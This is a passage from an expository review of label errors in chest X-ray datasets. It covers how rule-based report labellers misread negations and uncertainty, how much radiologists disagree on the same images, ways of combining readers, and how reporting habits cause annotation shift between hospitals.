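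Irvin and colleagues built the CheXpert labeller on the same kind of graph. The program finds the mentions in the impression, then checks each one against rules for uncertainty, rules for negation and further rules for uncertainty, in that order. The order matters for a phrase like "cannot exclude pneumothorax". One negation rule treats whatever follows "exclude" as absent, but the rule for "cannot exclude" runs first and marks the mention as uncertain. NegBio had no rule for such double negatives, and Peng and colleagues list them among its main errors. Radiologists also often write long phrases without a verb, which are another main source of error because the program that draws the graph can parse them incorrectly.

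CheXpert counts a mention as positive if it matches none of the rules. This default is sensible because a radiologist who sees fluid just writes "moderate bilateral effusions", with no special word to mark it as present. But if a radiologist denies a disease in words the rules don't cover, the report is labelled positive for that disease. One positive mention outweighs any number of negatives, so a single misread sentence can produce the wrong label even when the software reads every other denial correctly.

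### How "no consolidation" becomes pneumonia

The report on the lymphoma patient ended with the line "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia." The CheXpert labeller gave this patient a positive label for pneumonia, probably as follows:

1. It finds two mentions, "consolidation" and "pneumonia".
2. In the graph, "no" attaches to "consolidation". So does "to suggest", and "pneumonia" is the object of "suggest".
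3. "Consolidation" matches a negation rule and becomes negative. "Pneumonia" matches no rule, because "no" isn't attached to it, and becomes positive by default.
4. There is no other mention of pneumonia in the impression, so the final label is positive.

Rafferty and Rajan publish the report and its labels but not the rules that produced the labels, so the third step is a reconstruction. It fits the one rule given as an example in *Radiology Text Analysis System (RadText)* (2022), a toolkit that includes NegBio. That rule marks "pneumothorax" as negative in "There is no pneumonia or pneumothorax" because the graph attaches "no" directly to the finding.

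Rafferty and Rajan show a second patient, a woman with a cough, whose report ends "No definite focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia." The labeller also marked her positive for pneumonia, though both radiologists who checked her image found nothing wrong. It made the same mistake on nearly the same sentence, so the error isn't random. Radiologists use this stock phrase when a doctor suspects an infection and the lungs look clear.

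Even a low rate of missed denials can make many positive labels false, because radiologists deny some findings much more often than they affirm them. Johnson and colleagues compared the labellers with a radiologist's reading of 687 Boston reports. The CheXpert labeller recognised 91% of the denials of pneumothorax and 71% of the denials of pneumonia. Radiologists denied a pneumothorax in about 43,000 MIMIC-CXR reports, so missing 9% of these denials would produce about 3,800 errors. The dataset has only 9,317 positive labels for pneumothorax, and if all those errors became positive labels, about four in ten of the positives would be false. The true share is probably lower, because some missed denials are labelled uncertain or left blank. In Chandrashekar and colleagues' counts, CheXbert agreed with 82% of the CheXpert labeller's positives for pneumothorax.

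### What to do with "may represent"

Software has more trouble recognising uncertainty than negation, and the difficulty seems to depend on the hospital. Irvin and colleagues tested their labeller on 1,000 Stanford reports, and Johnson and colleagues tested it on the 687 from Boston. The table gives the F1 score for each task.

| Finding | Negation, Stanford | Negation, Boston | Uncertainty, Stanford | Uncertainty, Boston |
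|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.750 | 0.781 | 0.817 | 0.473 |
| Consolidation | 0.981 | 0.936 | 0.924 | 0.214 |
| Edema | 0.962 | 0.765 | 0.796 | 0.207 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.971 | 0.940 | 0.707 | 0.511 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.977 | 0.918 | 0.762 | 0.167 |

The rules for uncertainty worked well at Stanford, where they were developed, but badly in Boston. Different human labelling conventions are unlikely to explain this, since a radiologist from the Stanford team labelled the Boston reports using the same guidelines. However, the Boston sample was small, with only eight reports of uncertain pneumothorax, and Johnson and colleagues had chosen it to include enough of the rarer findings. The pneumonia result is the most reliable because it is based on 62 uncertain reports. These make up 9% of the sample, close to the 8.3% of Stanford studies labelled uncertain for pneumonia, so a difference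 in the frequency of uncertain reports can't explain the drop in performance.

Even when software correctly labels a finding as uncertain, researchers have to decide whether to count it as negative, count it as positive, or drop the study. The table shows the percentage of studies that would be positive under each rule, calculated from the published counts. The Boston counts leave out labels on which the CheXpert labeller and NegBio disagreed (under 1% for these findings).

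| Finding | Dataset | Uncertain = negative | Uncertain dropped | Uncertain = positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | CheXpert (Stanford) | 2.4% | 2.7% | 10.8% |
| Pneumonia | MIMIC-CXR (Boston) | 6.9% | 7.5% | 14.7% |
| Atelectasis | CheXpert (Stanford) | 15.6% | 18.5% | 31.3% |
| Atelectasis | MIMIC-CXR (Boston) | 19.8% | 20.7% | 24.1% |
| Consolidation | CheXpert (Stanford) | 6.8% | 7.8% | 19.6% |
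| Consolidation | MIMIC-CXR (Boston) | 4.6% | 4.7% | 5.9% |

Pneumonia is 2.8 times as common in Boston as at Stanford if uncertain labels count as negative, but only 1.4 times as common if they count as positive. Consolidation is more common at Stanford, and the same change widens the gap from 1.5 times to 3.3 times. Atelectasis is more common in Boston under one rule and at Stanford under the other. A researcher who compares these datasets could find a prevalence shift in either direction even if the patients don't differ.

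No single rule for handling uncertain labels suits every finding. Irvin and colleagues trained networks under several rules and tested them on 200 studies that three radiologists had labelled from the images. For atelectasis, counting uncertain labels as positive gave an AUC of 0.858, against 0.811 for counting them as negative. For consolidation, counting them as negative gave the higher AUC, 0.932 against 0.899, although that difference could be due to chance. This seems to be because Stanford radiologists often report "atelectasis versus consolidation", which makes both uncertain, and the radiologists who labelled the images tended to settle on atelectasis. "Possible atelectasis" in a Stanford report also usually meant that the radiologist thought it likely. Radiologists elsewhere may use "possible" for findings they doubt, in which case the best rule for Stanford would be wrong for their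 reports.

### When the label fits the report but not the image

A label can be wrong for an image even when the software read the report correctly. A radiologist writes one report for the whole study, and the datasets attach its labels to every image. A small pleural effusion often shows on the side view before it shows on the front view, so the front image can be labelled positive for an effusion that nobody can see in it. How often this happens depends on how many side views a hospital takes.

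Counting unmentioned findings as negative also creates errors. *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (Oakden-Rayner, 2019) reports many images in ChestX-ray14 that show a hernia but have no hernia label.

Software can also confuse conditions that share a name. "Emphysema" usually means damaged, overinflated lung tissue, but "subcutaneous emphysema" is air trapped under the skin, often after an injury or an operation. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, found that 86% of the ChestX-ray14 images labelled emphysema showed air under the skin. A network trained on those labels could score well on ChestX-ray14's own test images, which contain the same mistake, but miss emphysema at a hospital that labels it correctly.

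Oakden-Rayner couldn't find any pattern in which images were labelled infiltration, consolidation or pneumonia, and suspected that the differences were mostly arbitrary. This makes it less surprising that the Maryland network did so badly on Spanish "infiltration". The pneumothorax labels have a different problem, because 80% of the positive images contained a chest drain. Often the lung had already re-expanded, so the label matched the patient's record but the image no longer showed a collapsed lung.

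### How many labels are wrong?

Oakden-Rayner reviewed 50 ChestX-ray14 images for each label and judged whether they showed the finding. He applied two rules, a permissive one that accepted anything that could plausibly be the finding and one closer to normal practice. The last column of the table is the precision that Wang and colleagues published for their software. They measured it against human annotations of reports from Indiana because they had no checked labels for their own reports.

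| Label | Correct, permissive rule | Correct, clinical rule | Correct according to Indiana reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 70% | 52% | 100% |
| Atelectasis | 80% | 50% | 99% |
| Pleural effusion | 74% | 70% | 93% |
| Pneumothorax | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Infiltration | 66% | 36% | 74% |
| Pneumonia | 60% | 50% | 66% |
| Emphysema | 14% | 10% | not tested |
| Normal | 76% | 62% | 87% |

Oakden-Rayner blames the gap on the reports, which leave out findings that the doctors already know about or don't need. Such omissions can explain why many "normal" images weren't normal, but not why 30% of the images labelled cardiomegaly showed no enlarged heart, because leaving a finding out of a report doesn't create a positive label. Some of those labels probably came from radiologists who knew more about the patient or used a different threshold for an enlarged heart, and some from software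 that did worse on Maryland's reports than on Indiana's. The review can't separate these causes. It also relied on one reader, who worked from images with so few grey levels that the heart was often solid white.

The most dramatic figure comes from Cohen and colleagues, who compared the original ChestX-ray14 labels with labels that radiologists later gave the same images and found an F1 score of only 10% for pneumonia. The two sets of labels were for different things, so the low score doesn't prove that the original labels are worthless. The new labels came from a public competition in which one radiologist marked each image for lung opacity, meaning any abnormal white area, and Cohen and colleagues counted every opacity as pneumonia. That made 9,555 of 30,227 images positive, whereas only about 1,350 images in all of ChestX-ray14 are labelled pneumonia. Even if all 1,350 were in the competition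 set and had an opacity, F1 would be 2 × 1,350 / (1,350 + 9,555), or 25%. Most of the shortfall from a perfect score therefore comes from using one name for a narrow label and a broad one, though 10% is still well below 25%.

Oakden-Rayner cites a fairer comparison, in which another team had radiologists label a test set from ChestX-ray14. The original labels had an F1 score of 0.288 against the radiologists' labels. Other radiologists scored only 0.35 to 0.44, so disagreement among radiologists limits how high any labels could score.

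Rafferty and Rajan asked two radiologists to check 120 images from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from CheXpert, with 20 images for each of six labels. The radiologists agreed with 52% and 59% of the labels in MIMIC-CXR, and with 49% and 50% in CheXpert. They accepted at least three quarters of the "no finding" labels but only 15–45% of the pneumonia labels and 20–40% of the pneumothorax labels.

Rafferty and Rajan then checked the reports for the images where at least one radiologist had rejected the label. In CheXpert, the report supported the radiologist in 64 of 70 cases, the label in five and neither in one. In MIMIC-CXR, it supported the radiologist in 61 cases, the label in eight and neither in five. The MIMIC-CXR counts add up to 74, although the paper gives the total as 71. With either total, the report supported the radiologist in more than 80% of cases. This is the best evidence that the software,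 and not just the difficulty of reading X-rays, produces many of the wrong labels.

The audit doesn't show that half of all labels are wrong, because it took 20 images per label. That gives rare, difficult findings as much weight as common ones, whereas most images in the full datasets are negative for most findings. The two radiologists could only agree or disagree with each label, not answer "possibly", and they gave opposite answers for about a fifth of the images. The 15–40% agreement for "lung cancer" also understates the labeller's accuracy, because its actual label was "lung lesion". Rafferty and Rajan renamed it on a radiologist's advice, but a lesion can be a harmless scar.

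### When wrong labels cause a shift

Wrong labels do less damage than these numbers suggest if they have nothing to do with the image. Suppose a labeller misses a share m of the patients who have a finding and wrongly flags a share f of those who don't, whatever their images look like. If an image has probability p of showing the finding, it gets a positive label with probability

f + (1 − m − f) p.

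This increases with p as long as m and f add up to less than 1, so a network that learns from enough of these labels will still rank the images correctly. With m = 0.3 and f = 0.02, an image with a p of 0.05 gets a positive label 5% of the time, and one with a p of 0.60 gets it 43% of the time. The network needs more training data and its scores are too low for the sicker patients, but if m and f are the same at both hospitals, there is no shift between them.

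Suppose the second hospital has m = 0.1 and f = 0.1. The same two images now get positive labels 14% and 58% of the time. This change in labelling is annotation shift, and it happens even if the radiologists at the two hospitals agree about every patient. The images still rank in the same order, but a cut-off from the first hospital will be wrong at the second.

Hospitals could easily differ in this way. Peng and colleagues ran a program that spots medical terms, without any rules for negation, on two sets of reports. Only 13.8% of the findings it picked out were positive in the Indiana reports, compared with 72.3% in 900 reports from a national hospital. With NegBio's rules, the figures rose to 89.8% and 94.4%. Where radiologists list everything they don't see, a labeller has many more chances to record an absent finding as present. The language of the reports also matters. Bustos and colleagues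 labelled most of PadChest with a neural network trained on Spanish reports, and there is no reason to expect it to make the same mistakes as a labeller that uses English grammar rules.

Errors do the most harm when they depend on something visible in the image, because they can then change the ranking. The lymphoma patient had a port under the skin, a device for giving drugs such as chemotherapy. Chemotherapy weakens the immune system, so doctors often order imaging for these patients to rule out pneumonia. If radiologists write "no focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia" and the labeller wrongly records pneumonia, a network could learn that a port is a sign of pneumonia. At a hospital where radiologists just write "no pneumonia", the labeller would get it right, and relying on the port would fail.

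### Would better software solve the problem?

Language models don't depend on a list of grammatical patterns, so they should have little trouble with sentences like that one. CheXbert was an early step in this direction, and Chandrashekar and colleagues found some evidence that it improved on the CheXpert labeller. They checked the veterans' labels against the diagnosis codes in the patients' records, leaving out patients whose code was dated more than a week from the X-ray. About 70% of CheXbert's positive pneumonia labels had a matching diagnosis, compared with 50% of the CheXpert labeller's. The diagnosis codes didn't come from either program, though they don't prove that a patient had the disease.

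More recent labellers use general-purpose language models. In *RadPRISM*, Drexel, Fritzsche and colleagues (2026) used an open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B, to extract 19 kinds of finding from the reports of 203,602 examinations in Munich. Three radiology residents corrected its output for 200 reports. Measured against their corrections, the model had a median F1 score of 0.89, with a range of 0.71 to 0.99 across the fields. These scores may be slightly high, because people correcting an answer tend to keep parts they wouldn't have written themselves. They also aren't obviously better than those of Stanford's CheXpert labeller, which averaged 0.95 for finding mentions, 0.90 for negation and 0.77 for uncertainty, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. Drexel and colleagues found that the remaining errors clustered in the fields where the residents disagreed with each other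 about what the report meant. Stronger models already exist and should reduce the errors further, but they can't resolve those disagreements.

Cohen and colleagues doubt that better labelling software would solve the problem, because the two programs used to label MIMIC-CXR already agree closely. The largest disagreement for any finding is 2.6%, for cardiomegaly. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the software is consistent and that the problem more likely comes from the radiologists.

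The two labellers aren't independent, which weakens this argument. Johnson and colleagues ran NegBio with the CheXpert labeller's list of phrases, and both programs rely on the same kind of graph. They also miss similar shares of the reports that describe pneumonia as absent, 27% for NegBio and 29% for CheXpert. Two programs that make the same mistakes will agree with each other. And since most reports don't mention most findings, much of the agreement comes from both programs leaving a finding blank.

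CheXbert works differently enough to be a better test. In counts from Chandrashekar and colleagues, it also gives a positive label to 97% of the MIMIC-CXR reports that the CheXpert labeller marks positive for atelectasis, 96% for pleural effusion and 95% for edema, but only 49% for pneumonia. Better software would therefore change few positive labels for effusion or edema, which also transfer well between hospitals, but could change about half of those for pneumonia.

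A new labeller would still have to work from the reports, which the NIH hasn't released for ChestX-ray14. Researchers outside the NIH therefore have to use the old labels or pay radiologists to look at the images again.

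## How much do radiologists disagree about the same image?

Researchers have known since the 1940s that radiologists who reread the same images won't all give the same labels. Yerushalmy (1947), in *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis*, describes a test of four kinds of X-ray film for finding tuberculosis. The researchers X-rayed the entire population of an American veterans' institution with all four, and five specialists read every film independently. Although the five had met beforehand to agree on their terms, one reader called 50 of the 1,256 standard large films positive and another called 100. If those two had worked at different hospitals with identical patients, tuberculosis would have looked twice as common at one as at the other.

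The readers were also inconsistent with themselves. They read the standard films again two to three months later, and one of them had missed, on his first reading, 22% of the films he called positive on his second. Most of the apparent difference in image quality between the standard film and the other three kinds came from the reader. On each of the other three kinds, this reader missed 24–30% of the cases he had found on the standard film. When Yerushalmy counted a case as positive, or as missed, only if at least three of the five readers said so, the figure fell to 10% for each kind.

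Garland's *On the scientific evaluation of diagnostic procedures* (1949) brought the problem to radiologists' attention, though many found it hard to believe. In later studies, he found that experienced radiologists missed about 30% of the chest films that showed disease. Researchers have since studied images of other parts of the body, and Cohen and colleagues cite Cockshott and Park's 1983 paper on bone X-rays among their evidence that radiologists can't be fully objective.

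Published error rates vary a lot, partly because they are percentages of different things. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) gives 3–5% for daily work and about 30% for retrospective studies. If 10 of 100 films show disease, and a radiologist misses three of them and wrongly flags one other, the error rate is 4% of all films but the miss rate is 30% of the films with disease. Many of these "errors" may not be errors. *Discrepancy and Error in Radiology* (Brady, Ó Laoide and colleagues, 2012) argues that a reading can be called an error only if the correct reading is undisputed, and prefers "discrepancy" for the rest.

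### Agreement by finding

For *Chest Radiograph Interpretation with Deep Learning Models* (Majkowska, Mittal and colleagues, 2019), Google had panels of three radiologists relabel part of ChestX-ray14. Cohen and colleagues examined the published votes and found that the three radiologists on a panel disagreed about airspace opacity (a pale area where the lung should contain air) in 10% of images and about nodule or mass in 6%.

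Those figures imply unusually good agreement. When three readers split, two of the three pairs disagree, so a 10% rate of split votes means two readers disagree on about 6.7% of images. About 35% of the images are positive for opacity, and two people guessing at that rate would disagree on 46%. Kappa is therefore about 1 − 6.7/46, or 0.85. The agreement may be this high because the radiologists discussed their disagreements anonymously online, as Steiner and Shetty (2019) describe in *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels*. Cohen and colleagues don't say whether they counted the votes from before or after the discussion. If they counted the later votes, the 10% includes only the disagreements that remained after discussion.

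*Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (Duggan, Reicher and colleagues, 2021) measured agreement at each stage. Six radiologists read each of 1,100 frontal X-rays from five Indian hospitals, in two panels of three that had no contact with each other. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted like kappa. The first column compares one reader from each panel, and the others compare the two panels' combined labels. Under the any-reader rule, a panel's label is positive if at least one member marks the finding as present.

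| Finding | Single readers | Majority vote | Any-reader rule | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace opacity | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Edema (moderate or worse) | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

These values are low for board-certified radiologists looking at full-resolution images. But the readers had no clinical information, and the researchers had deliberately included many cases that were probably abnormal, so agreement in daily work may differ.

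Agreement was also modest in newer panels. In *Clinician and radiologist chest radiography interpretation variability in a high-TB-burden setting*, readers of 240 X-rays had a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.70 for whether the lung tissue was abnormal. For cavities, the holes that tuberculosis can leave, their kappa was only 0.31, even though they gave the same answer on 82% of images. In *Early chest x-ray severity assessed by the MBrixia score*, three radiologists who scored the severity of COVID-19 pneumonia had a kappa of 0.48.

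In the COVID-19 study, the more experienced radiologist tended to give higher scores. In Duggan and colleagues' study, the less experienced panel (an average of six years, versus nine) found more abnormalities. Experience may well affect how radiologists label images, but the direction was not consistent across these two studies.

### Perception, threshold and definition

Two radiologists can disagree because one didn't see the finding (perception), one thought it too slight to count (threshold), or they use different names for it (definition). Duggan and colleagues sorted their panels' disagreements into similar categories and found that the main cause depended on the finding.

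Disagreements about fractures were almost entirely due to perception. If one radiologist had marked a broken rib, the other two generally accepted it once they looked again, which is why the any-reader rule works so well for fractures. Brady attributes 60–80% of radiologists' errors to failures of perception and the rest to misinterpretation. But those figures come from abnormalities that reviewers agreed on afterwards, so they probably leave out many disputes about whether a finding is pronounced enough to count or what to call it.

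Radiologists disagreed about edema and cardiomegaly mostly because they set different thresholds. Early data showed so much disagreement over whether images showed no edema or mild edema that Duggan and colleagues counted only moderate or worse cases. Even then, single readers had an alpha of just 0.23. A measurement can sometimes settle the disagreement. In one case, two of the three radiologists thought the heart was a normal size until the third measured its width against the width of the chest.

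Radiologists disagreed about airspace opacity mostly over its definition. They could see that something was there but disagreed about what to call it. Members of one panel were split between opacity and edema on 51 images. After discussion, they called 20 of these opacity, 11 edema, 15 both and five neither.

Doctors also disagree when they read chest X-rays for pneumonia. For *Reading and interpretation of chest X-ray in adults with community-acquired pneumonia* (2011), Moncada, Rueda and colleagues had a radiologist and a lung specialist read 211 X-rays without clinical information. The two agreed well on whether there were infiltrates in three of the lung's lobes, but poorly on the type of infiltrate. In the World Health Organization's *Bulletin*, Cherian and colleagues (2005) note that doctors treat the X-ray as the gold standard for diagnosing childhood pneumonia, although no validated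 definitions exist for reading it.

### When disagreement becomes a shift

Cohen and colleagues suspect that disagreement among radiologists is why models fail at new hospitals. But disagreement, like labelling errors, causes a shift only if it differs systematically between hospitals.

Let q(r, x) be the chance that radiologist r calls image x positive, and w(r) the share of a hospital's images that r reads. If the hospital assigns images to radiologists regardless of what they show, then

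p(y = positive | x) = Σ w(r) q(r, x), summing over the hospital's radiologists.

Suppose one group of radiologists calls a certain kind of faint patch pneumonia 80% of the time, and another group does so 20% of the time. If each group reads half the images at one hospital, that hospital will label such patches positive 50% of the time. If the first group reads only a tenth of the images at a second hospital and the other group reads the rest, the second hospital will label them positive 26% of the time. This difference in labelling is annotation shift, and it occurs even though both hospitals employ the same two kinds of radiologist.

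Training can make one hospital's labels differ from another's. *The utility of chest x-ray and lung ultrasound*, a review of research on children with severe pneumonia, describes a study in which doctors learned the World Health Organization's criteria for reading chest X-rays. After the training, they agreed with each other more often and diagnosed significant disease less often. If only one of two hospitals gives its doctors this training, its labels become more consistent but may differ more from the other hospital's. Differences in language or local convention could also make hospitals' labels differ.

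Duggan and colleagues had two panels read the same images. Even after each panel had discussed its disagreements, the second called more images positive for every finding except fracture, with 25–37 more positives for cardiomegaly and pneumothorax and 50–66 more for opacity, edema and nodule. The panels differed somewhat as two hospitals might, but because they read the same images, neither the scanner nor the patients can explain the difference.

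Radiologists can disagree because some use a stricter threshold than others. Suppose radiologists at hospitals A and B would rank 1,000 images identically, from most to least suspicious for opacity, but those at A call the top 300 positive and those at B call only the top 180 positive. A model that reproduces A's labels perfectly flags all 180 of B's positives, so its sensitivity at B is 100%. It also flags 120 of B's 820 negatives, so its specificity is 85% and its precision is 60%. If the model's scores follow the shared ranking, all of B's positives score higher than all of B's negatives, so the AUC is 1 and a higher cut-off would eliminate the false positives without missing any of B's positives.

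Kappa between the two hospitals is 0.68 in this example, about the same as the best values for cardiomegaly in the table above. Kappa can therefore be well below 1 even when radiologists see the same thing in an image and differ only in their threshold for calling it abnormal.

**A different definition.** Now suppose B also calls 180 images positive, but only 120 of them are the ones A finds most suspicious. The other 60 show edema, which B counts as opacity and A doesn't, and they are scattered evenly through A's 700 negatives. The 120 still score above all 820 of B's negatives. Each of the 60 scores below the 180 that A calls positive and B doesn't, and on average above half of the remaining 640. The AUC is

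(120 × 820 + 60 × 320) / (180 × 820) = 0.80.

| Hospital B's labels | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same scale, stricter threshold | 100% | 85% | 60% | 1.00 |
| Different definition | 67% | 78% | 40% | 0.80 |

No cut-off can fix the second model, because it puts the images in the wrong order for B.

With real models, a stricter labelling threshold usually changes AUC as well, because obvious cases are easier to rank than subtle ones. *Performance of a deep-learning algorithm for referable thoracic abnormalities on chest radiographs* scores one program on health-screening X-rays against three sets of labels. The program's AUC was 0.77 when all 618 people with an abnormality, identified mainly by CT, counted as positive. It rose to 0.84 when only the 405 abnormalities that three radiologists judged visible on the X-ray counted, and to 0.87 when only the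 227 clearly visible ones did. A model could therefore appear to improve at a new hospital just because the radiologists there label only clear cases.

The difference between threshold and definition may explain why edema was one of the three findings that transferred best between datasets in Cohen and colleagues' study, even though it was one of the two on which single readers agreed least in Duggan and colleagues' study. If radiologists mainly disagree about how much fluid counts as edema, a network can still rank the images correctly. Single readers agreed on fractures as well as on any other finding, but every network that Cohen and colleagues tested did very poorly on the fractures in Majkowska and colleagues' relabelled images. This comparison is only suggestive, because only 60 of those images were positive for fracture and the two studies used different patients, but it's a reason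 not to use the amount of disagreement to predict how well a model will transfer.

Agreement also depends on the images. The Google team had four other radiologists read the test images and compared their readings with the panels'. According to Steiner and Shetty, these radiologists found about 79% of the collapsed lungs in ChestX-ray14 but only 52% of those in a set from an Indian hospital group. Steiner and Shetty think the Indian cases were harder. Chest drains, which Oakden-Rayner found in most of ChestX-ray14's pneumothorax images, may also have made the collapsed lungs in that set easier to spot. So radiologists at one hospital can look less reliable than those at another because they have harder images to read.

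### Combining several readers

The simplest way to combine several radiologists' readings is a majority vote, which works well against random mistakes but doesn't correct errors from habits they all share. If three radiologists each get 20% of images wrong, independently of each other, the majority is wrong on only 10.4%.

The alternative in both Google studies was adjudication, in which radiologists try to settle their disagreements by discussion. In Duggan and colleagues' version, panel members took turns relabelling the image and leaving comments, without knowing who the others were, so that seniority wouldn't influence the result. Two rounds settled 88% of the disagreements. In the first panel, discussion reduced the number of images labelled positive for edema by 6% and increased the number for the other findings by 8–66%. A dataset with adjudicated labels may therefore seem to contain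 more disease than one with majority votes, even if the patients and radiologists are the same.

Discussion brings the members of a panel closer to agreement with each other, but not always with another panel. For nodules, agreement between the two panels fell from 0.37 to 0.33 after each held its discussion. The second panel more often settled on a "hedge" where the first said there was no nodule, and Duggan and colleagues counted hedges as positive.

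A third method, Dawid–Skene estimation, gives more weight to more reliable readers. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published it in 1979. It estimates each reader's sensitivity and specificity without knowing the right answers:

1. Take the majority vote as a first guess at which images are positive.
2. Compare each reader's calls with that guess to estimate the reader's sensitivity and specificity, and estimate what share of images are positive.
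3. Use Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each image is to be positive, given which readers said yes and which said no.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until they stop changing.

Suppose the method estimates that 20% of images are positive, that one reader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.95, and that two weaker readers each have 0.6 and 0.8. If only the strong reader says yes, the odds that the image is positive are

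(0.2/0.8) × (0.9/0.05) × (0.4/0.8) × (0.4/0.8) = 1.125,

or a probability of 53%. If the two weaker readers say yes and the strong one says no, the probability is 19%. A majority vote would give the opposite label both times.

In its basic form, the method assumes that readers make their mistakes independently once the true state of the image is fixed. Yerushalmy's data cast doubt on this. Five readers each read four kinds of film for every person, and 62 people had a majority of positive readings. If every reader had the same chance of missing every case, only one or two of the 62 should have had all 20 readings positive, but 21 did. Yerushalmy had to treat them as a separate group whose disease was too obvious to miss. Readers tend to catch the same easy cases and miss the same hard ones, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the method assumes.

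Dawid–Skene estimation also can't distinguish a convention from the truth. Suppose three readers correctly apply their own hospital's threshold from the earlier example. If two are from hospital A and one is from B, the method will treat A's labels as correct and estimate the sensitivity of B's reader at 60%. If two are from B and one is from A, it will treat B's labels as correct and estimate the specificity of A's reader at 85%.

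### What a consensus label leaves out

A consensus label doesn't record how close the vote was. In Yerushalmy's data, 21 people count as having signs of tuberculosis if all 20 readings must be positive, 62 if a majority must be, 91 if six are enough, and 262 if one is enough. Yerushalmy called the choice of cutoff arbitrary. If a dataset contains only the final yes or no, nobody can change the cutoff to match another hospital's.

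Researchers sometimes treat a consensus as a reason not to measure disagreement. In *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Dental Expertise in Diagnosing Periapical Pathosis*, a study of dental X-rays, three specialists read every image independently before they settled their differences. Those independent readings are what a reliability test needs, but the paper describes reliability testing as "not applicable" because the reference standard was a consensus.

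The loss matters most when each hospital forms its own consensus. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* tests a product at hospitals in two countries, where each hospital's own team set the labels. The teams used CT scans to decide whether an abnormality was present, which should prevent many disagreements. But each team also had to judge, for its own patients only, whether someone could reasonably have seen the abnormality on the chest X-ray. If the product does better at one hospital, readers can't tell from the labels whether that hospital's patients were easier to diagnose or its team was stricter about what counts as visible.

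## How do reporting habits and clinical context change what a label means?

The panels in the Google studies looked at images without any clinical information. A radiologist on duty knows why a doctor ordered the X-ray and writes the report to help that doctor decide what to do. Radiologists therefore leave out many visible findings and include some that they could not identify without knowing the patient's history.

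Jain, Smit and colleagues (2021), in *VisualCheXbert*, measured how labels from images differ from labels from reports on the 500 test studies in CheXpert. Five radiologists had labelled the images, and a radiologist labelled the impression section of each report without seeing the image. No software was used to label the reports, so errors by an automated labeller can't explain the disagreements.

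| Finding | Positive on the image, negative in the report | Negative on the image, positive in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 101 | 15 |
| Atelectasis | 75 | 31 |
| Edema | 26 | 49 |
| Pleural effusion | 11 | 65 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | 223 | 5 |

Intensive-care patients have repeated X-rays, and radiologists often don't mention an enlarged heart unless it has changed. Sometimes they describe it in the findings section but not in the impression. In contrast, they may report edema or effusion that looks too slight to count to someone who sees only the latest film, because the radiologist on duty can see earlier films. For example, a phrase like "decreased pulmonary edema" makes the report positive even if little edema remains.

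Jain and colleagues suspect that the largest gap between image and report labels, for enlarged cardiomediastinum, comes from the labelling instructions. The person labelling reports had to mark only the most specific finding, so when a report described cardiomegaly, they left the broader enlarged cardiomediastinum label blank, and blanks counted as negative. The image readers marked both. But at most about 65 reports were positive for cardiomegaly, so the instructions can explain less than a third of the 223 mismatches. Comparisons of image and report labels can still easily pick up differences like this that are unrelated to how radiologists work.

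### When omissions depend on the patient

Omissions are more harmful if they depend on something visible in the image. Jain and colleagues found that when a report affirmed atelectasis, the odds that the image showed a tube or other device were 0.28 times as high as when the report didn't affirm it. They suggest that radiologists don't bother to mention atelectasis in intensive-care patients because these patients have more serious problems.

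Suppose two hospitals each X-ray 1,000 patients with tubes and 1,000 without, and their images are identical. Atelectasis is visible in 400 of the patients with tubes and 100 of the others. Radiologists at the first hospital mention it in 10% of the cases with tubes and 80% of the cases without. At the second, they mention it in 80% of both. Now take a network that has learned only to recognise tubes. Its AUC is

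0.5 + (share of positives with tubes − share of negatives with tubes) / 2.

At the first hospital, 40 of the 120 positives and 960 of the 1,880 negatives have tubes, so the AUC is 0.41. At the second, 320 of the 400 positives and 680 of the 1,600 negatives have tubes, so the AUC is 0.69. The hospitals differ only in what their radiologists choose to write down, yet the network looks worse than chance at the first and moderately useful at the second.

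Context also affects which word a radiologist chooses. "Opacity" only describes a pale area, "consolidation" implies that something has filled the air spaces, and "pneumonia" names an infection as the cause. The same pale area might be pneumonia in a patient with a fever and edema in one with heart failure. Radiologists often leave the diagnosis to the doctor who ordered the X-ray. In *Automated identification of pneumonia in chest radiograph reports in critically ill patients*, two physicians read 2,466 intensive-care reports and classed 6.5% as positive for pneumonia. They classed 41.7% as "possible", either because the findings could have had another cause or because the answer depended on clinical information missing from the report.

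### The same X-rays labelled twice at Cambridge

*Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of labels from images and labels from reports. Two consultant radiologists labelled 650 frontal X-rays from Cambridge University Hospitals, taken between 2019 and 2021, without seeing the patient's history or the report. They separately labelled the 650 reports without seeing the images. A senior radiologist settled their disagreements about the images.

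Of 794 positive image labels, 469 (59%) were negative in the reports, and of 618 positive report labels, 245 (40%) were negative on the images. A report also counts as negative for any finding it doesn't mention. Nearly all the report negatives for atelectasis are of this kind, since one of the report readers found atelectasis explicitly ruled out in only two reports.

The 59% somewhat overestimates how often reports omit findings. Fytas and colleagues describe it as covering 12 findings, but their counts add up to 794 only if "no finding" is included. The image labels call 121 X-rays normal, while the first report reader gave that label to 16 reports. At least 105 of the 469 mismatches are therefore normal images rather than omitted findings. Excluding all 121 normal labels leaves at most 364 mismatches out of 673, or 54%.

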